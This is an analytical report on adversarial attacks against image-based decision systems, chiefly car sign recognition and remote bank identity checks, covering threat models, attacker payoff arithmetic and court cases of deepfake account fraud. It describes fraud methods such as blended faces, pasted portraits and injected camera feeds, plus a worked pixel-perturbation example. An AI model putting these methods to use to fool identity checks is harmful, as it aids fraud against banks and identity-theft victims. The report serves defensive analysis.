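# Security of AI systems that make consequential decisions from images

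## How a system turns an image into a decision

In an image-based decision system, a trained model's interpretation of a photograph or sensor signal determines, or largely determines, an action. Examples include a car that brakes for a stop sign and a bank that opens an account after comparing a selfie with a passport photo. These systems pose an unusual security problem because someone outside the organisation can attack them without breaking into a computer, by changing the street or face that the camera records.

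Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US standards agency NIST, traces the earliest work to 1988. Such attacks defeated spam filters in 2004 and neural networks that recognise images in 2013.

The rest of this report relies mostly on two examples. The first is a car that reads stop signs and speed-limit signs. The second is a bank that opens accounts remotely, using a photographed identity document and a selfie to meet its legal duty to establish who its customers are ("know your customer", or KYC). Both involve the same sequence of stages: a scene, a sensor, a perception model, a decision rule and an action.

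### The car

The scene is a 30 mph street with a stop sign at the end, and the sensor is a camera behind the windscreen. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the manuals and websites of the 15 best-selling car brands in the US and found camera-based sign reading in at least 13. Cars with more automation carry more sensors. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list radar, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) alongside cameras. In their account, the software filters, synchronises and calibrates these signals, and sometimes fuses them, before trying to recognise anything.

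Next, a trained perception model turns the pixels into labels and positions. For each video frame, it outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1, such as "stop sign, 0.92". A rule then compares each score with a threshold, say 0.60. (Both numbers are invented, but the arrangement is standard.) The system counts boxes above the threshold as detections and discards those below it. If the stop sign's box were discarded, the rest of the software would treat that patch of roadside as empty.

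A score of 0.92 for "stop sign" measures how well the pixels fit what the model learned to give that label in training. It does not mean there is a 92% chance that the sign is there. Engineers can check such scores against outcomes and adjust them until they behave like probabilities, but the adjustment is reliable only for images like the ones they checked.

A single detection rarely triggers braking. A tracker first links detections from frame to frame, a planner then sets the car's intended position and speed, and a controller turns the plan into braking and steering. An ordinary tracker discards a detection within about three seconds, but many production cars store some detections for longer. In tests of commercial vehicles, Wang and colleagues found that once the system had detected a sign, it stored the sign's type and location until the car had passed it, however long that took.

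In a car with driver assistance, the driver can also see the sign and brake, but has little time to do so. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) put the braking distance at 30 mph at around 15 metres and filmed their test sign from 45 metres inwards. A car covers those 30 metres in a little over two seconds, and a driver who waits to see whether the car will brake uses up most of that time. A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel. Waymo, the largest US operator, has remote staff whom the car can contact for extra information in challenging or uncommon situations. This helps when the software detects a difficulty, but a confident misreading would not prompt it to contact them.

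### The bank

At the bank, the scene is an applicant holding up a document, and the sensor is the applicant's own phone. This differs greatly from the car, because the bank doesn't own the camera and can't see what it is pointing at.

Several models then process the pictures. One reads the document and looks for signs of forgery. Another checks whether a real person is in front of the camera at that moment (a liveness check). A third compares the selfie with the portrait on the document and returns a similarity score. If the score is 0.81 and the cut-off is 0.75 (both invented figures), the system treats the faces as a match and opens the account, provided the other checks pass too.

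Someone at the bank chose 0.75 as the lowest similarity score that counts as a match between a customer's face and their passport photo. A higher cut-off would turn away more impostors, but also more honest customers, for example those whose passport photo is nine years old. No cut-off eliminates both errors, so the system will always accept some images it should reject, and an attacker only has to produce one of them.

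The rule that combines the models' scores needs as much scrutiny as the models themselves. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) attacked deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users, to which they had full access, and often found weaknesses in the programmed logic that joined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to stop an invalid input, the models after it processed data they were never built for, and making each model more accurate did not fix this. At the bank, a face matcher will score a photograph of a screen if the liveness check lets one through.

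A human can step in more easily here than on the road, since an applicant can wait an hour. Systems commonly send only doubtful cases to staff, for example every match score between 0.70 and 0.80, so staff don't see a score of 0.81. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that worked this way, in which analysts reviewed the cases the image model marked as uncertain. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 that attackers had doctored to evade the model. The analysts would not have seen doctored pages that the model misclassified with high confidence.

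### Fooling the model and fooling the system

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In the classic laboratory case, the change is so slight that a person still sees an ordinary stop sign, but the model labels it as something else. The change doesn't have to be slight, however. The people who doctored those web pages cropped, masked and blurred images, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. Evtimov and colleagues, working in the industry, similarly judged crude attacks to be more probable than computed ones and just as hard to stop.

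What a test result means depends on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target model, including its structure, learned parameters and training data. Few outsiders know this much about a commercial product, but researchers run white-box tests because they represent the worst case. Withstanding a good white-box test is therefore some reason to trust a model, though a model that fails one may still be hard for an outsider to attack.

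In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the model's internals. They can send it inputs and observe the outputs, or they can use a transfer attack, building the image against a model they have and hoping it also works on the target. Sign-reading systems in cars are closed products, and Wang and colleagues regard the transfer attack as the most realistic threat to them. Many cases fall between black-box attacks and attacks with full knowledge, such as when the attacker knows a model's structure but not its parameters.

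An attack can succeed at the model level, by fooling the perception model in single images, or at the system level, by changing what the whole system finally does. Most published attack success rates are model-level, and they can be badly misleading about how often an attack changes the system's final action.

In a 2023 simulation study, Wang and colleagues tested published attacks that hide stop signs from detectors. They printed the doctored signs at full size, filmed them from a range of distances, and fed the measured detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and a controller. The most effective attack had a 71% success rate against its detector, but the simulated car never ran the stop sign in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. It never ran the sign under the other attacks either.

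Part of the explanation is how the 71% was calculated. It is the miss rate averaged over nine distance bands between 4 and 45 metres, and beyond 20 metres that particular detector also missed the unaltered sign. The same average for an unaltered sign is about 66%, so most of the 71% was due to distance, and the doctored sign added about five points.

Whether an attack succeeds also depends on timing. Another detector still detected the altered sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker had registered it just before a car travelling at 30 mph would have to start braking. This is only limited reassurance, because the earlier attacks had not taken braking distance into account. When the same researchers redesigned them to account for the whole car, the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points.

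The memory in commercial cars widens the gap between the two kinds of success, lowering overall success for hiding attacks and raising it for appearing attacks. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect a sign that isn't there. If a single detection is enough to store a sign, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. If there are n such moments, and an attack has an independent probability p of succeeding at each, hiding succeeds overall with probability pⁿ and appearing with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten moments, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time succeeds overall in 35% of approaches, while one that creates a false sign 10% of the time succeeds in 65%. Neighbouring video frames resemble each other, so real figures will lie somewhere between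 these and the single-frame rates, but the asymmetry between the two attacks remains.

### What a good safety record measures

The systems these attacks target often have excellent records. There is no good reason to doubt, for example, that Waymo's driverless cars crash less than human drivers. Waymo announced in September 2026 that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. According to its data page, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for people driving in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, as reported in ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often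 than human drivers*.

A crash rate is an average over the situations that traffic happens to produce. If p(x) is how often situation x comes up and e(x) is the chance that the system gets it wrong, the crash rate estimates the sum of p(x) · e(x) over all situations. An attacker instead looks for the situation with the largest e(x) among those they can create, and controls how often it occurs.

A pattern of marks on a stop sign could make a certain model fail every time, yet appear through weather or vandalism in only one sign encounter in a billion. It would add one billionth to the model's average error. Test drives would almost certainly miss it, and the published test results would be accurate without it. But if someone painted the pattern on a sign, every car using that model would misread that sign until the paint was cleaned off.

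Driving more miles does not show how safe the cars would be under attack. Waymo models its crash counts with a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for rare events, which assumes that crashes are independent and occur at a steady rate. More miles make the estimate of that rate more precise, but only for driving like that already done. An attack changes the rate at a place the attacker chooses, and the failures occur together because cars that run the same software share its weaknesses. On its page, Waymo presents the figures only as a record of past driving, and it uses a separate review to judge whether a release is safe enough before the cars go out.

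The record provides some evidence about attacks. Any crashes in which sign tampering injured people during those 271 million miles are already in the count, so such attacks were rare, ineffective, or both. The data can't show whether that is because the attacks are difficult or because nobody tried them.

The bank's supplier may measure how often its face matcher confuses two strangers, using pairs picked at random. But a fraudster can choose a document whose portrait resembles them, or prepare the selfie, and try again the next day if it fails. A trick that works 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of working at least once in 50 independent tries. Attackers seem to need this kind of persistence in practice. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system. The researchers also distrust benchmarks that include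 attacks, because a benchmark fixes what the attacker can do, and people who studied high-scoring defences first have repeatedly defeated them.

### The argument in four premises

The case for treating image-based decision systems as exposed can be put as four premises:

1. The decision has value to someone.
2. Outsiders can supply or shape the input.
3. They can make the model err on purpose.
4. The error leads to action before anyone checks.

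The argument depends on all of them. If any one is missing, what remains may be an interesting laboratory result or an ordinary reliability problem, but it is not a working attack.

All four appear to have held in at least one case involving identity checks. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, which verified people's identities for US state unemployment offices, detected more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. That count excludes any attempts it missed. In 2022, according to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey got fake driving licences verified through ID.me while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

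The case of the car is less clear. The second premise clearly holds, since anybody can walk up to a road sign. The fourth nearly holds, because the driver has two seconds to react and may be looking elsewhere. The first is doubtful because it isn't obvious what a stranger gains when a car runs a stop sign. The third is also doubtful, because an attack with a 71% success rate against a detector caused no violations until someone designed the attack around the whole car.

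## Working out who would attack and what they gain

People may not attack an image-based decision system even if it is easy to fool. Whether they do depends on what they would gain, which differs greatly between the car and the bank.

### Comiter's case

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019), a paper for policymakers published by Harvard's Belfer Center, argued early on that such systems would attract attackers. It opens with a hypothetical terrorist who needs no bombs, only electrical tape. He sticks a few pieces on a stop sign, and a self-driving car mistakes the sign for a green light. Comiter writes that this would cause a crash at one quiet junction, but would cripple the whole transport system if done at the busiest junctions of major cities. He prices the tape at $1.50 and concludes that the attacker would clearly get a good return.

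Comiter argues that a model learns patterns from a finite set of example pictures, while an attacker can produce endless variations that the set doesn't contain. The weakness comes from how the model learns rather than from a programming mistake, so there is no bug to patch. He infers that the danger grows as AI takes over critical tasks, and he names five attractive targets: content filters, the military, law enforcement, civil society, and human jobs handed to machines. He doesn't list remote identity checks separately, although criminals have targeted them.

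Comiter describes attackers with several goals. Some want to cause damage, for example by making a car ignore stop signs. Others want to hide something, such as terrorist propaganda, from a filter. An attacker may also want the operator to stop trusting the system, for instance by making a security camera raise so many false alarms over stray cats that its owner switches it off. Comiter adds that people living under an autocratic government might have good reason to fool its cameras.

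The technical argument has held up better than the economic one. Comiter counts a crippled transport system as the gain from the tape, but that is a gain for a terrorist who wants the damage and worth nothing to people who commit crimes for money. The $1.50 also leaves out the work of finding out where to put the tape, and the example assumes that the cars will fail. The simulated car described earlier did not fail until researchers designed the attack around its braking distance.

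### What an attack pays

An attacker who is after money can expect to make:

N(pV − c) − F − expected penalty

N is the number of attempts, and p is the chance that one attempt succeeds against the whole system. At the bank, an attempt succeeds only if it results in an open account, so fooling the face matcher alone doesn't count.

V is what one success is worth to the attacker, which can be far less than the harm done. For a thief who breaks a 400-euro car window to steal a 50-euro radio, V is 50 euros.

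Each attempt costs c, which covers things like a stolen identity document, a new phone number and an hour's work. The attacker pays the fixed cost F once, for software, equipment and learning the method. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by how bad the punishment would be for this particular attacker, in money.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fraudster spends 2,000 euros on setup and then submits 100 account applications at 20 euros each. If 30% succeed and each account is worth 500 euros to him, an average application brings in 0.30 × 500 = 150 euros, or 130 after its cost. The 100 applications make 13,000 euros, which leaves 11,000 after setup and before any penalty.

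The bank would have to reject almost all of the attacker's applications to make the fraud unprofitable. If it improved its checks enough to stop 90% of them, he would still make 1,000 euros. He would break even if it stopped 92%.

The fixed cost limits how many people can attempt the fraud. A fraudster who spends 2,000 euros needs 16 applications to recover the money, which may put off an amateur. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* gives a much lower price in its headline. If such a kit worked as well as the hypothetical 2,000-euro set-up, three applications would recover its price.

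The expected penalty can outweigh all the other terms in the formula. If each application carries an independent 1% chance of leading the police to the fraudster, the chance over 100 applications is about 63%. If he regards a conviction as equivalent to losing 20,000 euros, his expected penalty is about 12,700 euros, and the scheme loses money on average. A fraudster beyond the reach of the police can set this term close to zero, and one who wrongly believes he won't get caught may do the same. Such mistakes are one reason the formula is only a rough guide to what people do, even when it shows correctly which attacks are profitable.

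Real attempts also affect each other. A bank that notices the same bathroom tiles behind thirty selfies can quickly close all thirty accounts, sharply reducing V for each of them. Even when the result is positive, the attacker may have a better option. A criminal who needs bank accounts could pay students to open real ones and hand over the cards, so fooling the face matcher has to be more worthwhile than that.

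### Why an altered sign pays a thief nothing

The same fraudster would earn nothing by attacking the stop sign on the 30 mph street, because nobody receives money when a car runs it. V is therefore zero, and the formula gives −Nc − F before any penalty. Since p drops out, the fraudster loses the same amount whether the attack fools every car or none.

An attacker who targets the sign must get V from somewhere else. A saboteur, like Comiter's terrorist, counts the damage as the gain, but still has to compare the tape with other ways of doing the same damage. Removing the stop sign or covering it with a bin bag affects human drivers as well as machines and requires no knowledge of the model. The altered sign's advantage is that human drivers respond to it normally, so nobody reports it, and only cars with the targeted software fail. That would be more useful to someone trying to ruin one manufacturer,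 or discredit driverless cars in general, than to someone who wanted casualties.

Extortion could give an attacker a financial motive. Someone who found a pattern that one carmaker's cars misread could demand payment for keeping quiet. V might be large, since recalls are expensive, and N need only be one. But the carmaker would be buying only a promise of silence, whereas a gang that has encrypted a company's files can sell it the key. The carmaker could spend the money on fixing its software instead, and the police would have a chance to catch the extortionist when he collected.

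Insurance fraudsters already stage collisions and claim for injuries, so their gain from an attack would be an ordinary insurance payout. They could in principle cause a collision by making a car brake hard for a sign that isn't there. But a driverless car is a risky target because its cameras record the fraudster and the seconds before the impact.

Few protesters seeking attention or pranksters seeking amusement will spend weeks optimising a sticker. They need F and c to be close to zero, which currently limits them to crude methods. This could change if someone published a pattern that worked on a common car and that anyone could print, because the fixed cost, F, would then be close to zero for everyone else. People have stolen stop signs to hang on bedroom walls for decades, so many people are clearly willing to interfere with one for no profit.

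### What people have done to driverless cars

The documented interference is at the cheap end of this range. In July 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel showed that placing a traffic cone on a driverless car's bonnet immobilised the car until somebody removed the cone. They did this to Waymo and Cruise cars, filmed it, and encouraged others to copy them while the state was deciding whether to let both companies expand.

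This is an attack through the scene, since the activists controlled the car by changing what its sensors picked up. It needed no knowledge of machine learning, because a driverless car is supposed to stop when it meets something it can't resolve, and anyone who wants to stop one only has to supply such an object. The activists wanted stationary cars and publicity, and they got both at the cost of a cone.

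Other attackers didn't try to fool the sensors. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown set fire to a Waymo car in February 2024, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. An attacker who wants to put driverless cars out of action can burn them instead of using adversarial examples.

Outside research and demonstrations, there is no documented case of anyone altering a road sign to make a car's perception model misread it. Some attempts may have gone unrecognised, since a car that missed a doctored sign would look much like a car that missed a dirty one. The formula provides a good explanation for the lack of recorded attacks that doesn't depend on how robust the cars are. If someone found a way to make money from a misread sign, a carmaker could infer very little about future attacks from their past absence.

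### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

At the bank, V is clearly positive. A 34-year-old man from Amsterdam used doctored pictures to open 47 online accounts in other people's names at ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank. According to Security.NL, a Dutch security news site that quotes the judgment at length, the Amsterdam court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended, and ordered him to pay the bank just over 13,000 euros. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto's van slachtoffers* (2026) gives the date of the sentence as 17 June 2026.

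He used three kinds of manipulated image. The first was a selfie that blended his own face with the face on the identity document. The second was an identity document onto which he had pasted a different photo of its owner, taken from social media or an earlier data leak. The third was a document whose passport photo blended his face with the owner's. Blending works because a face partway between two people can score above the matcher's cut-off when compared with either of them.

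He got some of the identity documents cheaply by posing as a landlord on Marktplaats, a Dutch classified-ads site. He offered a flat in Amsterdam and asked would-be tenants for a copy of their ID. The court could not establish where he got the rest. Police found 39 identity documents and pictures of bank cards on his phone, along with a method for getting past Jumio, a commercial identity-checking platform. He had also asked ChatGPT how to get around banks' identity checks.

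He was caught because of a mismatch between two pictures that any clerk would have noticed. In May 2025 the bank started an investigation after what prosecutors called an internal signal, and found an account for which the passport showed a woman and the selfie showed a man. Security.NL reported from the trial in March 2026 that this account was already open, so the pictures had passed the automated checks, which were the only checks they had to pass.

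Police and prosecutors alleged 46 bank accounts, the figure in DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, but according to coverage of the judgment, the court found 47. The court awarded more than twice the 6,240 euros in compensation that prosecutors had requested.

The man claimed that somebody else had made the deepfakes. He told the court that he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, that another person had taken over his computer remotely, and that the files on his phone might have come from Telegram links. The court had planned to give its verdict on 31 March but instead ordered a further examination of the phone to find out when and how the files had got there (Security.NL, *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie*). In June the judges noted that the face shape, hair and beard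 in the pictures matched his, and that the backgrounds showed places in Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands where he had stayed. He did not deny being the man in the photos.

The case fills in part of the payoff formula. 47 applications succeeded, but the coverage does not report how many failed, so p remains unknown. Both c and F look low. The compensation works out at about 280 euros per account, but that measures the bank's loss and is a poor guide to his income.

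An account in a stranger's name is valuable because criminals can move stolen money into it. Criminals used these accounts for cash withdrawals and for helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank. *More fraud in payments in 2025* (2026), from the Dutch central bank (DNB), reports about 658,000 fraudulent payments worth 198 million euros in 2025, or roughly 300 euros each. These figures cover every kind of payment fraud, including stolen cards, so they indicate the size of the market that such accounts serve but not how much of it depends on fooling identity checks.

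As for the penalty, he had convictions for property crimes from 2022 and 2023, and put his own face into the pictures anyway.

### Other attacks on identity checks

Spanish police made a similar arrest in the Murcia region in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification*. They accuse a man of posing as 30 different people in 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates, which let the holder sign documents electronically in someone's name. The provider checked applicants over live video. He allegedly swapped his face for another in real time, sent the result in place of the camera's picture, and used special lighting to imitate the security features of genuine identity documents. His own face appeared when the video lagged for a moment.

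These are accusations, and the account does not include the number of successful attempts. Still, the choice of target fits the formula. A certificate is worth more to a fraudster than a single bank account because he can reuse the same false signature in repeated frauds. A higher V justifies a higher c, which may be why this man took the trouble to arrange lights.

Fraudsters were using deepfakes against facial recognition before the current generation of AI tools. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how two fraudsters attacked the facial recognition in China's tax system in 2018. They animated high-definition photos of real people with a deepfake app, then used a modified phone to send the result to the recognition software, bypassing the camera. With the false identities they ran a shell company that issued fake tax invoices. They appear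 to have had no limit on attempts, so they could keep trying until one worked.

The suspects in Amsterdam and Murcia were discovered because they made mistakes. A more careful attacker would have matched the sexes or tested the video connection, and might not appear in any court record. The known cases are therefore a minimum count of attacks, and they probably make attackers seem less careful than they are.

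Official reports suggest that opening accounts with AI-generated identities is widespread, but they measure it poorly. FinCEN (2024), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, issued an alert in November 2024 after banks began reporting more suspected deepfakes in 2023. It concluded that criminals had opened accounts with identities probably made with generative AI. They used these accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other crimes, including cheque, loan and unemployment fraud. The alert gives no totals, and the underlying reports record what banks suspected.

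According to FinCEN, banks often discovered the fakes after the account was open, either by re-examining the documents used to open it or by noticing unusual activity, such as money being sent on as soon as it arrived. A reverse image search sometimes matched a customer's portrait to an online gallery of AI-generated faces.

Interpol's *African Cyberthreat Assessment Report 2026*, published in June, gives larger numbers. According to Biometric Update's summary, AI was a component in 55% of the cybercrimes reported in Africa in 2025, and deepfake incidents rose sevenfold between the second and fourth quarters of 2024. The report also describes a shift in identity theft from stealing passwords and other credentials towards using synthetic identities and AI to get past biometric checks. The 55% is not an estimate of attacks on image-based systems, because a scam email drafted by a chatbot also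 has an AI component. The sevenfold rise is hard to interpret without the starting number.

Interpol nevertheless recommends biometric checks for every SIM card registration and every new financial customer on the continent. These checks may well reduce fraud overall, but they would also greatly increase the number of decisions that depend on a picture of a face, giving anyone who learns to fool the checks more opportunities to do so.

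### How much weight vendors' figures can bear

Many statistics on this kind of fraud come from companies that sell protection against it. These companies see a lot of attacks, so their evidence is useful, but they profit when banks are worried. The numbers they quote need to be judged separately from the conclusions they draw.

Fabio Panetta, governor of the Bank of Italy, said in July 2025 that deepfakes or false identities lay behind roughly 250 out of 500,000 new accounts opened online, or one in 2,000. *Beyond frictionless KYC*, from Keesing Technologies, a company whose business is checking identity documents, quotes him and calls this a clear sign that AI-assisted account fraud is booming. But a single figure can't show growth, and this one includes false identities that involved no AI. The true rate is higher because some fakes go undetected, but neither the governor nor the company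 can know how many.

A bank where one in 2,000 accounts is fraudulent may still have a serious problem. Most applicants are honest, so a low share of fraudulent accounts is little evidence of how often a fraudulent application succeeds. If 250 fraudsters got in, their success rate, p, would be 50% if 500 had applied, but 1% if 25,000 had. The bank needs p to judge its checks, and the share of fraudulent accounts gives only Np, the number of fraudulent applications that succeeded.

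Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports another such figure from an executive at Feedzai, a fraud-prevention company. In a survey, 12% of US fraud victims said they had noticed a deepfake or other AI in 2025. Victims can miss a good fake or blame AI for an ordinary lie. The survey also doesn't isolate identity checks, so it is of little use for assessing the threat to the bank's selfie check.

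### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Most research attacks on image models rely on gradients. The attacker takes the target model, or a copy of it, and calculates which small change to each pixel would push the output furthest towards the wrong answer. They make those changes and repeat the calculation until the model fails. Sceptics within the field argue that real attackers do not use this method, and the evidence so far supports them, since there is no documented criminal attack on an image-based decision system that used gradients.

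Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers subvert machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given academic defences low priority. In a February 2023 talk on the paper, they said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then examined pages that a commercial phishing detector was uncertain about, from the same case in which attackers had cropped and blurred their images. Most of the pages were simply unlike anything in the model's training data.

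A 2021 contest shows why skilled people may not bother computing gradients. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose internals they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place method, but research papers usually count the queries an attack needs and leave out human time. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three stated a cost in money, and those covered only expenses.

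The claim that real attackers don't compute gradients is still repeated. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, cites it to argue that expensive defences against such attacks are poor value in that field. However, the evidence for the claim is still only a lack of observed cases. A gradient-made image that works produces a confident wrong answer, which nobody reviews, and investigators who found such an image might not recognise it. Apruzzese and colleagues ended their talk by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answered that they couldn't prove it yet.

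In a 2024 paper, Eykholt and colleagues criticize how much access researchers assume attackers have. They examine a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from a detection model. To know even 30% of a week's access records, the employee would have to know of about 24,700 requests. A doctor who saw 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would know of 140. Someone with the access that the attack assumes would probably work in the IT department and could bypass the model altogether.

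Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed four attacks and weaknesses from outside the academic literature. Security researchers found or carried out three of them, and criminals carried out the fourth, the Chinese tax fraud. In every case the attacker could query the model freely or had found a leak that exposed it. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that academic researchers skip the reconnaissance stage of an attack, when a defender has a good chance of detecting the attacker.

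In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI in industry how much access outsiders have to their systems. Only 4.1% reported that third parties could access both the model and its inputs, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% reported the access needed for a black-box attack. Most of the published black-box attacks the paper compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but companies tended to allow fewer than 100, none at all, or an unlimited number. Only 4.8% set a limit in the range that researchers had studied most.

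These percentages don't transfer directly to the car or the bank. About 9% of the respondents' companies were in the automotive industry and 5% in finance and insurance. The answers also cover every kind of AI system, including those that outsiders never interact with, while the car and the bank are designed to take input from strangers. The white-box figure applies better to these two cases, since carmakers and banks have no reason to give out their models.

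The fraud cases support the sceptics' claim that attackers use simple methods, but they also show how much those methods can achieve. The man who opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO used AI to manipulate faces, but there is no sign that he computed gradients or anything else about the bank's model. His blended selfies were still adversarial examples. Banks should therefore take attacks on their models seriously even if real attackers don't compute gradients. They should test first against blended faces, pasted portraits and replaced camera feeds, because criminals are known to use them.

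The payoff formula helps explain the preference. In an experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, a standard black-box attack needed 63 queries on average to fool a small image classifier. If each query were an account application at 20 euros, one successful picture would cost about 1,300 euros and yield an account worth 500. The real cost could be higher, since the attack needs the model's scores and an applicant normally learns only whether the bank accepted the application. A face matcher is a different kind of model, so the figure of 63 is only illustrative.

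An attacker could avoid most of those applications with a transfer attack. Instead of spending heavily on each attempt, the attacker would need skill and computing power up front, and less of both as tools improve and spread. For now a blended selfie is cheaper. If banks learn to catch blended selfies reliably, the cheaper method will succeed less often, and criminals will have a reason to reconsider the more expensive one.

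## Tracing the routes to the decision

In both the car and the bank, an attacker can try to influence the decision at six points: the scene, the sensor, the link that carries the picture to the model, the model's response to inputs the attacker chooses, the training data and purchased components, and the rule that acts on the model's output.

### Six entry points

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Trace it leaves | New with machine learning? |
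|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | A place in front of the camera | The altered object, and any saved images | Old, except for objects that fool only the model |
| Sensor | A light, laser or radio source within range | Little after the attacker switches it off | Old |
| Link from sensor to model | Control of the device or its software | Signs of tampering on the device | Old |
| Model's response to chosen inputs | An account, a bought copy or a similar model | Runs of similar queries, if they go to the target | Mostly new |
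| Training data and components | A way to publish data or supply a model | The data or model itself, if someone kept it | New for data, old for components |
| Decision rule | Knowledge of the rule, or a job that allows changing it | Use that looks ordinary, or a logged change | Old |

Changing the scene usually takes the least access. Anyone can reach a stop sign, and the bank asks applicants to hold things up to a camera. Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed to attack a car's camera as low, because a printed patch in its line of sight can be enough. An attack on lidar takes a calibrated laser. Showing the bank's real camera something false, such as a mask, a print or a screen, is called a presentation attack. Disguises and vandalised signs are much older than machine learning, but an object that looks normal to everyone who passes while a model misreads it is new. An altered sign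 stays in the street as evidence, whereas the bank has only the images it saved, because the fraudster keeps his mask.

An attacker can also interfere with the sensor, for example by shining a laser into it. This matters mainly for the car, since a fraudster has little reason to interfere with his own phone's camera. Armies were already jamming radar in the Second World War.

The link between the sensor and the model carries the picture as data, and an attacker who can replace that data doesn't need a convincing mask or sign. This link is one of the harder routes into the car because it runs through the vehicle's own wiring and software, which the attacker has to break into first. It is one of the easier routes into the bank, where it starts inside a phone that the applicant owns. Replacing the camera's feed with prepared images is called an injection attack, and it was the method used in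 the Chinese tax fraud. Evtimov and colleagues judged that physical patches and projections require much more of an attacker than replacing the raw image.

The attacker may also study the model by sending it inputs and observing its outputs. A carmaker can't stop a customer from driving past home-made signs in a private yard, and a fraudster may be able to open an account with the same face-matching service that the bank uses. Guessing passwords is an older form of this, but a model's score can also show roughly how close each attempt came to succeeding, which a password check doesn't.

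Attackers can also tamper with training data or components earlier, perhaps years before anyone deploys the system. This could affect a carmaker that trains on downloaded road scenes or a bank that buys its face matcher from a supplier. Attackers have long corrupted suppliers, but publishing pictures to change how a product behaves is new.

People can exploit the decision rule if they learn its limits, such as which match scores staff review or how many attempts the bank allows. An employee could also lower the cut-off. In the car, appearing attacks are easier because the rule stores a sign after a single detection.

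Gupta and Passerone produce a less detailed map by a different method. They match sixteen known attack points in biometric systems, such as face recognition, to the parts of a car's vision system, and group them into three surfaces: data, models and inputs. They conclude that inputs are the most exposed, because patches, printed signs and lights are cheap and require no access to the model. They ranked the surfaces by judging access and effort rather than counting incidents, but their ranking agrees with the bank fraud cases, where criminals also manipulated the input.

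In many attacks, the attacker learns about the model through one entry point and delivers the attack through another. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that some attacks on machine learning need little or no access to the victim's network, which gives defenders less chance to notice them. For example, someone who prepares a picture entirely on their own computer has contact with the bank only when they submit it.

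### Why many tiny changes can reverse a decision

Crude attacks need no mathematics, but a computed attack can be much harder to see. A very simple model shows why it works.

Suppose a stop-sign model takes a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies every brightness x by a learned weight w and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

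A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative score means "no stop sign". Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a real stop sign scores +0.5.

An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel with a positive weight and brightens each pixel with a negative weight, all by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but across 10,000 pixels the changes lower it by 1.0, from +0.5 to −0.5. The model no longer detects the sign, although each pixel has changed by only 1% of the range from black to white, or about two and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

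If an attacker moves each of n pixels by ε, and the pixels' weights have average size m, the score shifts by ε · m · n. The visible change depends on ε, while the effect on the score also grows with the number of pixels. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this calculation to argue that even a plain linear model is open to such attacks if its input has enough pixels.

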